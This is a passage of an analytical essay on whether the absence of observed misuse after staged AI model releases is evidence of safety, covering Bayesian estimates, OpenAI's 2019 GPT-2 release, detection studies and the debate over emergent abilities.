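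The analysts did not rule out the area already covered, and they made a second map that assumed both beacons had failed. This map gave a high probability to the place where searchers found the wreck in 2011. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that nobody would have found the wreck if the searchers had ruled out the area already covered.

Stone and colleagues also allowed a 70 per cent chance that the first six days of searching from the air and from ships had been ineffective for reasons they could not identify. A developer can do the same. If s would be 0.8 with working monitoring, but there is an even chance that the monitoring doesn't work at all, s for one silent period should be 0.4. This raises the estimate for the model at 4 from 12 per cent to 29.

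Monitoring can fail in the same way over several periods in which no misuse is reported. Suppose the monitoring catches either all misuse or none, with equal probability. One period without reports lowers the estimated probability of misuse from 40 to 25 per cent. A second leaves it at 25, because monitoring that missed misuse in the first period would also miss it in the second. Treating the two periods as independent would give 14 per cent. This matters for open weights because people run the model on their own machines, which hinders monitoring at every stage.

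Attackers may also wait. If they expect a much better model in three months, they have less reason to build tools around the current one. If this reduced s from 0.5 to 0.1, an absence of misuse would lower the estimate for the model at 5 only from 50 to 48 per cent. A developer who announces a rapid series of releases may therefore learn less from each one.

### When the threshold moves or the prior is wrong

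The calculation treats T as fixed, but defenders adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that adaptation can let society benefit from capabilities that also have harmful uses without taking unacceptable risks. If better filters raised the threshold by one point during the observation period, a model at 5 would be no more dangerous than the model at 4 had been, and its chance of being past the threshold would be 25 per cent instead of 37.5. If better tools for attackers lowered the threshold by one point instead, the chance would be 50 per cent. Koh and Sanguanmoo include such defences in their model, but assume that a technology's harms are at least as hard to mitigate at a larger scale.

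The choice of prior is a more serious problem. A uniform prior puts only 10 per cent of the probability between 4 and 5. Suppose the developer should have put 50 per cent there, because many of the steps in an attack become reliable at about the same level. A model at 5 then has a 90 per cent chance of being past the threshold before the release, and an 87.5 per cent chance after silence with s at 0.5. Even with perfect monitoring of the smaller model, silence would reduce the chance only to 83 per cent. Silence at 4 is equally likely for any threshold above 4, so it doesn't help determine which of these priors is right.

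One response is to assume as little as possible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and then calculates with the worst prior that fits them. If all a developer can defend is a 40 per cent chance that T is below 4, the worst prior puts the other 60 per cent just above 4. The model at 5 is then certain to be past the threshold, whether or not misuse was seen at 4. To get a lower probability, the developer needs independent evidence about the step from 4 to 5.

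Even if capability rises by a tiny amount each month, misuse can begin abruptly between one model and the next, so smooth progress is not evidence that the next model won't be misused. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that in a "continuous" world, where AI systems become steadily more useful, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. MIRI, a research institute critical of OpenAI's approach, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that predicting progress doesn't make a situation safer if the predicted outcome is extreme.

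Developers may also expect the wrong kinds of misuse. After two years of offering its models through an API, OpenAI reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". A lack of reports of the misuse a developer expected is no evidence about kinds that nobody thought to look for.

Engineers who test self-driving cars sometimes carry a safety record over from one version to the next. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for this that assume the change is an improvement, so the new version should be at least as safe as the old. For misuse, the comparable assumption is that the new model is at least as risky as the old, because a more capable model is usually at least as useful to an attacker.

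## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it had trained all four sizes but published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. Even the largest produced reasonable samples only about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI released the other three sizes at intervals of roughly three months.

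| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Multiple of the previous size | Mean credibility with readers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 6.91 |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and some accounts still use those figures. The largest model has more than 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, but each model was less than three times the size of the one before it.

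OpenAI had the largest model from the start, so it did not have to predict that model's capabilities from those of the smaller ones. From May it shared the two largest sizes with outside partners, who could test them directly. It still had to forecast how people would use the largest model once anyone could download it, and it based that forecast partly on how people had used the smaller ones. A developer that publishes one model while still training the next has to forecast both the next model's capabilities and how people will use it.

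### What readers believed

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their early experiments, which Solaiman and colleagues describe, they gave the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations from each model and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure for each of the two larger models was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. Quality varied even among the selected stories, and one from the 774M model scored higher than the real article.

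Choosing the best stories imitates a propagandist who checks drafts before posting them. A propagandist who keeps three or four drafts out of 20 reads five to seven for each one kept. If reading a draft takes 2 minutes and writing a story takes 30, that is 10 to 13 minutes of reading instead of 30 minutes of writing. Even the 355M model, which OpenAI published in May, would then have saved time, provided its best stories were good enough to post. If this rough calculation is right, propagandists willing to check drafts had a useful tool six months before the largest model came out, and something other than poor quality explains the lack of visible misuse in those months.

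In October Kreps and McCain ran a larger study without the hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the same three models, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

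The average rose by 0.65 points from the 355M model to the 774M model, which was statistically significant, and by 0.19 points from the 774M model to the 1.5B model, which was not. Kreps and McCain expected that even this smaller difference would become significant with more respondents, so their result doesn't show that the two larger models were equally good. Nineteen of the 1.5B model's 200 readers gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. The counts for a score of 9 out of 10 were also 19 and 14. But a difference of five readers in 200 could easily be chance.

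The scores differed so little partly because readers forgave mistakes. Accuracy varied more with model size than believability or clarity did, but readers cared more about plausibility than accuracy. One reader of a 355M story complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another reader thought a story from the same model was "very well researched". Several readers suspected fake news, but none said that a machine might have written the stories.

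These findings are all based on a single news event. The respondents were better educated than the American public, and more of them were women and Democrats. Kreps and McCain also tested the models one after another instead of randomly assigning readers to them. A more serious limitation is that they measured how credible one story seemed to one reader. A spammer who wants to send thousands of messages unchecked needs to know how often the model writes something useless, and an average credibility rating is only a rough guide to that.

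### Propaganda from a fine-tuned model

Another partner, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, studied what extremists could do with GPT-2 if they trained it further. Its researchers collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. They prompted each copy with a phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, then fed the last sentence of its output back in three times. They generated about 50 longer texts from each copy this way.

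The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources. The researchers had a program sort the texts into four topics by their wording, and the texts clustered clearly by ideology. In one lapse, a text from the white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to attacks on Islam. The researchers traced this to the manifesto of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, which sets out arguments against Christianity to refute them.

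The study showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda with a consistent ideology. But the researchers compared ideologies, not model sizes, so OpenAI couldn't learn from their results how much more useful the 1.5B model would be to an extremist than the 774M model already online.

### Detectors trained on small models

Platforms can remove machine-written text if they can recognise it, so OpenAI measured how detection changed with model size. It trained a simple classifier, based only on the frequency of words and word pairs, to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 88 per cent of the time for the 124M model and 74 per cent for the 1.5B model, so its error rate more than doubled.

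Those figures are for a temperature of 1, at which the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose a different sampling setting. When OpenAI restricted the choice to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, accuracy fell only from 97 per cent for the smallest model to 93 per cent for the largest. For the largest model, accuracy differed by 19 percentage points between the two settings, more than the 14-point gap between the smallest and largest models at temperature 1.

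OpenAI then built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, and it recognised the 1.5B model's output with about 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose one post in 100 on a platform is machine-written and the detector misclassifies about 5 per cent of both human and machine-written posts. People would still have written about five in six of the posts it flags. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

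Detection results also show how well defenders can apply what they learn from a small model to a larger one. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on text from larger GPT-2 models worked well on text from smaller ones, but training on text from smaller models made detectors worse at recognising text from larger ones. A detector built after the first stage of a release is therefore likely to become less reliable at later stages.

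Detectors trained on a smaller model's text are less accurate on a larger model's text, and the loss depends on how much the models differ in size. Solaiman and colleagues trained one detector on text from the 774M model and another on text from the 1.5B model, which is about twice as large, sampling both models in the same way. They then tested both detectors on text generated by the 1.5B model with three sampling methods. The detector trained on the 774M model's text was at most one percentage point less accurate than the other.

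Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that a detector trained on a smaller model can sometimes identify a larger model's text better than a detector trained on the larger model. They trained detectors on short texts from 13 models. On news written by the 1.5B GPT-2, the detector trained on the 774M version was 4.4 points more accurate than the one trained on the 1.5B version. On the 774M model's news text, the detector trained on the 1.5B model was 4.9 points less accurate than the one trained on the 774M model. OpenAI had reported the opposite asymmetry. Pu and colleagues suggest that a smaller model makes similar errors to its larger relative but in greater variety, so a detector trained on it learns more of them.

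In the same study, Pu and colleagues trained a detector on text from eleven models, including every size of GPT-2. It worked poorly on the two much stronger models they had left out, GPT-4 and a later version of GPT-3. On news, it was right about 43 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 52 per cent for GPT-3, no better than chance. On film reviews, it was right about 63 per cent of the time for both.

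Some detection methods require no training and rely on the probabilities that an existing model assigns to a text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) reports that, with these methods, small models are better than large ones at detecting text generated by other models. An early release of a small model may therefore still be of some use to defenders after attackers have moved on to a larger model.

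### What the monitoring could see

OpenAI looked for misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found talk of spam and phishing and a few explicit plans for misuse, but nobody sharing malicious code.

Talk of misuse had declined by the middle of May, just as a model almost three times larger became available. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier interest to press coverage of the February announcement, and noted that the people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. The talk seems to have followed publicity more than capability, which makes it a poor early warning of misuse.

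OpenAI had much less evidence about skilled groups. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but it said that it could not devote significant resources to countering state-backed groups and left that to specialists. In November OpenAI acknowledged that it "cannot be aware of all threats". It may have had a fair chance of noticing misuse by amateurs who post on public forums, but it probably had almost no chance of noticing misuse by an intelligence service.

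The last observation period was also short. OpenAI published the 774M model on 20 August and the 1.5B model on 5 November, eleven weeks later. The absence of reported misuse in that time could provide only weak evidence that the larger model would not be misused.

### Why OpenAI released the largest model

OpenAI drew different conclusions from the Cornell experiments in August and in November. In August, when it released the 774M model, it reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had found hand-picked GPT-2 stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. It said such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November it said the newer scores made it "more inclined to release" the 1.5B model, because the gain in credibility over the 774M model seemed small.

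In August OpenAI considered how credible the text was, and in November how much more credible it was than text from a model anyone could already download. The November comparison better measures what a release adds, but a developer that relies on it at every stage can justify releasing any series of models if the steps are small enough. If ten successive releases each raised credibility by 0.19 points, no single release would look risky, but together they would add 1.9 points, nearly three times the difference that Kreps and McCain had found significant between the 355M and 774M models.

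A small average gain can also make a model's outputs reliable enough to misuse. OpenAI acknowledged this in the same November post, saying that misuse would be more likely if outputs "become more reliable and coherent". The Cornell scores did not measure how close GPT-2 was to that point, so OpenAI relied on its own judgement that the model still needed too much human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently.

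OpenAI had other reasons for going ahead with the release. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how quickly other groups caught up. In August, two computer science students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which scored slightly worse than the original on most tests of prediction but better than OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model. In September, the software company Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release. In its November announcement, OpenAI said that others had published larger models, but that it had continued with its original plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

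The Brown copy had been online for almost eleven weeks when OpenAI published its own largest model. If nobody had visibly misused the copy, that was weak but direct evidence about a model of nearly the same quality, with no need to extrapolate from a smaller one. OpenAI also had the results of its partners' tests. A developer would not normally have these kinds of evidence about its next model, so GPT-2 was an easier test of staged release than it first appears.

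### Objections from other researchers

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a research and teaching group, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) the day after the February announcement. He estimated that the computing needed to copy the largest model would cost about $50,000 and that trial and error might double the bill. A government that wanted to influence a foreign election could easily pay that, but many of the people who might defend against it could not. Howard agreed that withholding the model gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. He thought release would bring malicious use sooner and withholding would leave fewer defences, and he said he didn't know which choice was right.

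*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made the strongest case for release. It described Grover, a model with GPT-2's design that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had trained on news. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers rated its versions more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 against 2.19 out of 3. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92 per cent accuracy against 73 per cent for the best alternative. The paper concluded that the public release of strong generators was important for defence. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued similarly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding a model delays research on countermeasures more than it delays replication.

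Other results from 2019 weaken this argument. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector did better than detectors of the same size built from GPT-2, so the best defence did not have to be a model that could also write the propaganda. Attackers could also often evade Grover's detector with some fine-tuning, since it missed most of the text from the Middlebury researchers' fine-tuned models. The detector was still of some use to defenders because it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. If it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, there would be reason to suspect that account.

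Shevlane points out that in any staged release, the developer has to say which of the model's capabilities are both dangerous and new, because holding back what people already have achieves nothing. This is hard because AI research usually advances in small steps, so there is rarely an obvious point at which to start holding back. Whether GPT-2 looked routine or like a breakthrough depended on the test. One critic noted that it had improved on the previous record for predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points of perplexity, and joked that this must be what made it dangerous, but on LAMBADA its perplexity was less than a tenth of the previous record.

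Focusing on what was new also narrowed the discussion of risk. OpenAI worried mainly about the misuse of GPT-2 for generating text, where it was clearly ahead of earlier models. Shevlane notes that governments could also use language models to search and classify large amounts of private text, but earlier models were already about as good at that, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference. Many other researchers took OpenAI's warnings for publicity, because a developer that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming credit for an advance.

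In August OpenAI named only four partner groups, and almost everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Shevlane argues that this limited access weakened the process. The Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models after failing to get the access to GPT-2 that they wanted, and those models then undercut the delay. The limited access also left OpenAI with little research to guide its decisions. The senior member recalled a colleague warning in April 2019 that the company was "nowhere near where we need to be" on such research. The evidence on credibility covered only one news story, and more outside researchers might have extended it to others.

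Shevlane also describes OpenAI's staged release of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions. OpenAI had been concerned about surveillance, among other things, but users combined CLIP with image generators to steer pictures towards a written description, a use that had not been high on OpenAI's list of concerns. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that this was now informing the company's thinking. Early releases can show a developer uses it would not have thought to test for, provided the early model is good enough to make them possible.

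### From a doubling to a hundredfold increase

As far as OpenAI could see, its forecast for the last stage was right. The final model was twice the size of one already public and came from the same family. Readers found its stories only slightly more credible, and detectors trained on the smaller model worked almost as well on the larger one. These results are only weak evidence about what would happen with a larger increase in size.

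OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came out in 2020 and was over 100 times larger than the largest GPT-2. The three Cornell scores were consistent with very different predictions of its credibility. If each doubling in size had added as much as the last one did, a model 100 times larger would have scored about 8.2 out of 10. If each had added the average gain per doubling over both steps, it would have scored 9.5. If the gains had kept shrinking as fast as they did between the first step and the second, it would have scored only 7.0, hardly better than GPT-2. Only tests on GPT-3 itself or on models of intermediate size could narrow this range.

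If OpenAI had at most doubled the model size with each release, it would have needed seven releases to reach a model 100 times larger. At three months each, they would have taken 21 months. OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 only through its API, which a member of its policy team described to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

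## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, which let researchers compare their abilities. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8 per cent of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model was right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect that the largest could add three-digit numbers.

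Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. If harmful abilities emerge this way, the misuse of a small model is a poor guide to the misuse of a larger one, however carefully the developer monitors it. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people score the models.

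### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used GPT-3's addition scores to show how poorly a model's overall progress predicts its progress on a particular task. Pre-training loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and compute, following a power law over several orders of magnitude. The researchers compared loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Three-digit addition is such a small part of what a model learns in training that the model can pick it up without visibly changing the overall loss.

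They gave two other examples. Google's DeepMind tested its Gopher model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60. The other example was a family of Google models that write computer programs. When their size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains.

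The programming result is the biggest problem for staged release because the jump came with a doubling in model size, the same increase as in the last step of OpenAI's GPT-2 release. The other two jumps occurred between models much further apart in size. GPT-3's largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest. A developer that doubled the size each time would have released three models between them, and would probably have seen the addition score rise with each one.

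Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless abilities as examples but warned that harmful ones might appear in the same way. They pointed out that a developer may not know what a published model can do, because nobody has yet tried the right input. The makers of AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 to run a fantasy game, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability and collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical example, models score no better than chance until training compute reaches some level, and well above chance after that. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations of training compute. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³, five times as much. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations scored no better than chance, while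 models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations, also failed. Google's PaLM had the same basic design but was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored above chance. Even the researchers who knew GPT-3 best had suspected its design or training when the problem was its size. A developer who saw several models fail to show a dangerous ability could likewise conclude, wrongly, that a larger model of the same design would not have it.

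Wei and colleagues also count techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with around 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but improved a model with 68 billion. A developer may therefore not learn from an early release that a technique would work on the next model, because outsiders may try it on the small one, find that it doesn't work and drop it.

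The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3, at more than twice its size, had not, possibly because its training data were better. Other researchers soon got an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design to follow instructions. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that tests of emergent abilities often give the model a few worked examples in the prompt, which makes it hard to separate the ability itself from the model's skill at copying a pattern.

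### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a model's accuracy on each token can improve smoothly while its score on the whole task seems to jump. Their paper is the best-known challenge to the idea that abilities appear suddenly.

The argument starts from the loss. Suppose the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law

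ℓ = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. The chance p of getting one token right is then e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1. If the answer is n tokens long and the researcher gives credit only when every token is right, the expected score is

p^n = e^(−nℓ),

the same formula as for a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the researcher instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected number is n(1 − p), which changes in proportion to the error rate. Both formulas treat errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, though they found that the resulting curves resembled the published ones.

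The table applies this to an invented family of models, for which each tenfold increase in size halves the loss on a five-token answer.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Chance that all 5 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
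| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, but the exact-match score in the last column stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs quickly.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. The smallest model gets about one question in 3,000 right on average, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. The second model would have about a 16 per cent chance of scoring zero on the same test. A researcher could easily conclude that neither model had the ability. If the researcher then tested only one much larger model, the graph would show a flat line followed by a sudden jump.

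Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation in three ways. They first asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, the models improved smoothly with size. They then generated more questions, and even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

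They then surveyed BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If models really gained abilities suddenly, the jumps should have shown up under most reasonable scoring methods. They appeared under at most 5 of the 39 methods that BIG-Bench's designers preferred. Wei had separately compiled a list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, and more than 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench examples on it used one of two methods. One was exact match. The other was the usual score for multiple choice, which gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise. (The figure would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two methods anyway.)

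Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump even though the answer is a single token. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent while a wrong option stays at 35, the score stays at zero and then jumps to one. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

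For the third check, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one set of small networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

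The image experiments prove that a scoring method can create an apparent jump, but not that it created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they weren't claiming emergence was impossible. They also suspected that chance had produced some of the reported cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 families of models, which gives close to 90,000 combinations in which to find a surprising curve. (The paper puts the number at about a million.)

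Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were at chance. But they could not tell from this improvement at what size the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues did not settle that question either. They drew smooth curves through the results of existing models, but a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate, and they did not withhold the largest model's score and try to forecast it from the others.

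### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some abilities still seem to appear suddenly when the scoring method is changed. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, repeatedly during training and compared the scores with the pre-training loss at the time. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size, so a large model early in its training performed like a small one much later in its training.

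On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in each language), all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The form of the questions can't fully explain the difference, because one of the eight, a reading comprehension test, was also a multiple-choice exam with worked examples in the prompt.

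Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams using the probability each model gave to the right option. This score is continuous, but it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, and their explanation for this is an effective reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Suppose a model always answers A with complete confidence on a test where the four options are equally often correct. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option a probability of 25 per cent, its score improves to 0.75, although it still can't tell which answers are right. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the questions. Du and colleagues argued that on the LaMDA tasks, too, only the largest model did better than this kind of guessing, though they had to assume how the published scores were normalised.

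The evidence is limited to the two exams. The mathematical problems were scored only by exact answers, so errors that accumulate over several steps could explain why those scores stayed at zero. The scores also rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend rather than jump. Even with a continuous score, a developer can see the trend only if its small model is already past the bend. A loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning level, because losses aren't comparable across different texts or across models that divide text into tokens differently.

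*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that a model of a given size either has an ability or lacks it. The researchers trained the same small models hundreds of times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

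At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers well and others could hardly do it at all, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained only one model at each size, as developers normally do, might see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck.

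The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single token. But ability did change abruptly between two and three layers. Models with one or two layers never learned to add the longer numbers, however they started, while some models with three layers learned to do it well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

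The researchers could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and randomised part of the final layers. They then trained 80 copies of each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups: one scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as guessing or better. The experiment therefore shows mainly that luck affects whether a model learns to take a multiple-choice test. It does not show that luck affects whether a model learns a dangerous skill.

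The results also complicate the claim that models with the same loss have the same abilities. The smaller copies of Qwen2.5 had similar training losses, which formed a single group, but their losses on MMLU questions formed two groups. Du and colleagues could have missed this kind of variation because they trained only one model of each kind. But damaging part of a finished model and retraining it may produce more variation than training from scratch.

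If chance matters this much for large models, a small model's failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one training run in five at a given size produces some harmful ability. A developer that trains one model has an 80 per cent chance of getting a model without the ability, and might conclude that models of that size are harmless. If ten developers each train one such model, the chance that at least one of the models has the ability is 89 per cent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers would need to find only that one.

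### Which score matters for harm

An attack usually either works or fails. A thief who gets only four digits of a five-digit code right can't get into the account, and a program written to take over a computer may crash if one number in it is wrong. For this kind of misuse, exact match is the right measure of harm, even if it exaggerates how much the model has changed. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that models improve smoothly, the harm can still arrive suddenly.

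Other misuse can succeed despite errors. Readers of GPT-2's news stories overlooked many mistakes, so for propaganda the number of errors may be a better measure than whether the text is perfect. But a reader might still excuse two mistakes and become suspicious at the third. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether human judgement has such thresholds.

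Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly also depends on how many times people try to use it. A model that succeeds once in 3,000 tries would probably score zero on a 100-question test, but a spammer who used it to send a million messages would have more than 300 successes. In misuse that relies on volume, a slight ability therefore shows up early and grows visibly from one model to the next. Few people attempt a difficult attack. If 20 people each try one that works one time in 50, there is a two-in-three chance that all of them fail, and the developer would then see no successful misuse even though the model could already sometimes succeed.

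A developer can still use the mirage argument by measuring something that changes before the attack succeeds. In the invented family above, the first two models would get about 0 and 2 out of 100 answers exactly right, which would fit almost any forecast. But the loss on those answers would have halved from the first model to the second. If the developer expects it to halve again with each of the next two tenfold increases in size, the fourth model should get about 37 per cent of the answers exactly right.

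Such a forecast is unreliable because two points cannot establish that the halving will continue. A small error in the predicted loss also causes a proportionally larger error in the predicted score as answers get longer. If the fourth model's loss were 0.3 instead of 0.2, its score on five-token answers would be 22 per cent instead of 37. On 20-token answers it would be 0.25 per cent instead of 1.8, a sevenfold difference. A developer therefore has to predict performance on each step more precisely when an attack requires more steps.

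A Korean test shows that measuring each step of a problem is promising and that looking only at the final answer can mislead. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) presents questions that require several simple steps of reasoning about Korean customs, up to a maximum of seven. In one type, a person says on a national holiday that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model has to work out the lunar calendar date three days after the birthday. In the other, the model has to infer someone's age from the way people speak to each other and then find that person's zodiac sign.

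Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations solved almost none of the questions. Above that level scores rose sharply, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 models, averaged 45 per cent. Son and colleagues then used GPT-4o to find the first mistaken step in each wrong answer. They fitted a straight line to the weaker models' results at each step and checked whether it predicted the results of the five best models. It did so at every step except the last.

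The last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, which is unlikely to require a new ability. Son and colleagues concluded that errors had probably accumulated over the steps, and supposed, without testing it, that dividing the task more finely would make the whole trend linear. But their result also makes sense if nearly all the weaker models scored zero on the last step, because a straight line through zeros predicts another zero, whatever happened in the earlier steps. There were only 50 questions of each type, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of solving each one would have had a 36 per cent chance of scoring zero.

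A developer who waits for reports of completed attacks learns only about attempts that succeeded at every step. To see progress on the earlier steps, it has to test the models itself. This requires no public release, so the developer can test a larger model before publishing it. An early release can help if outsiders report partial successes or devise better tests, but a lack of successful attacks is almost no evidence of how close people came.

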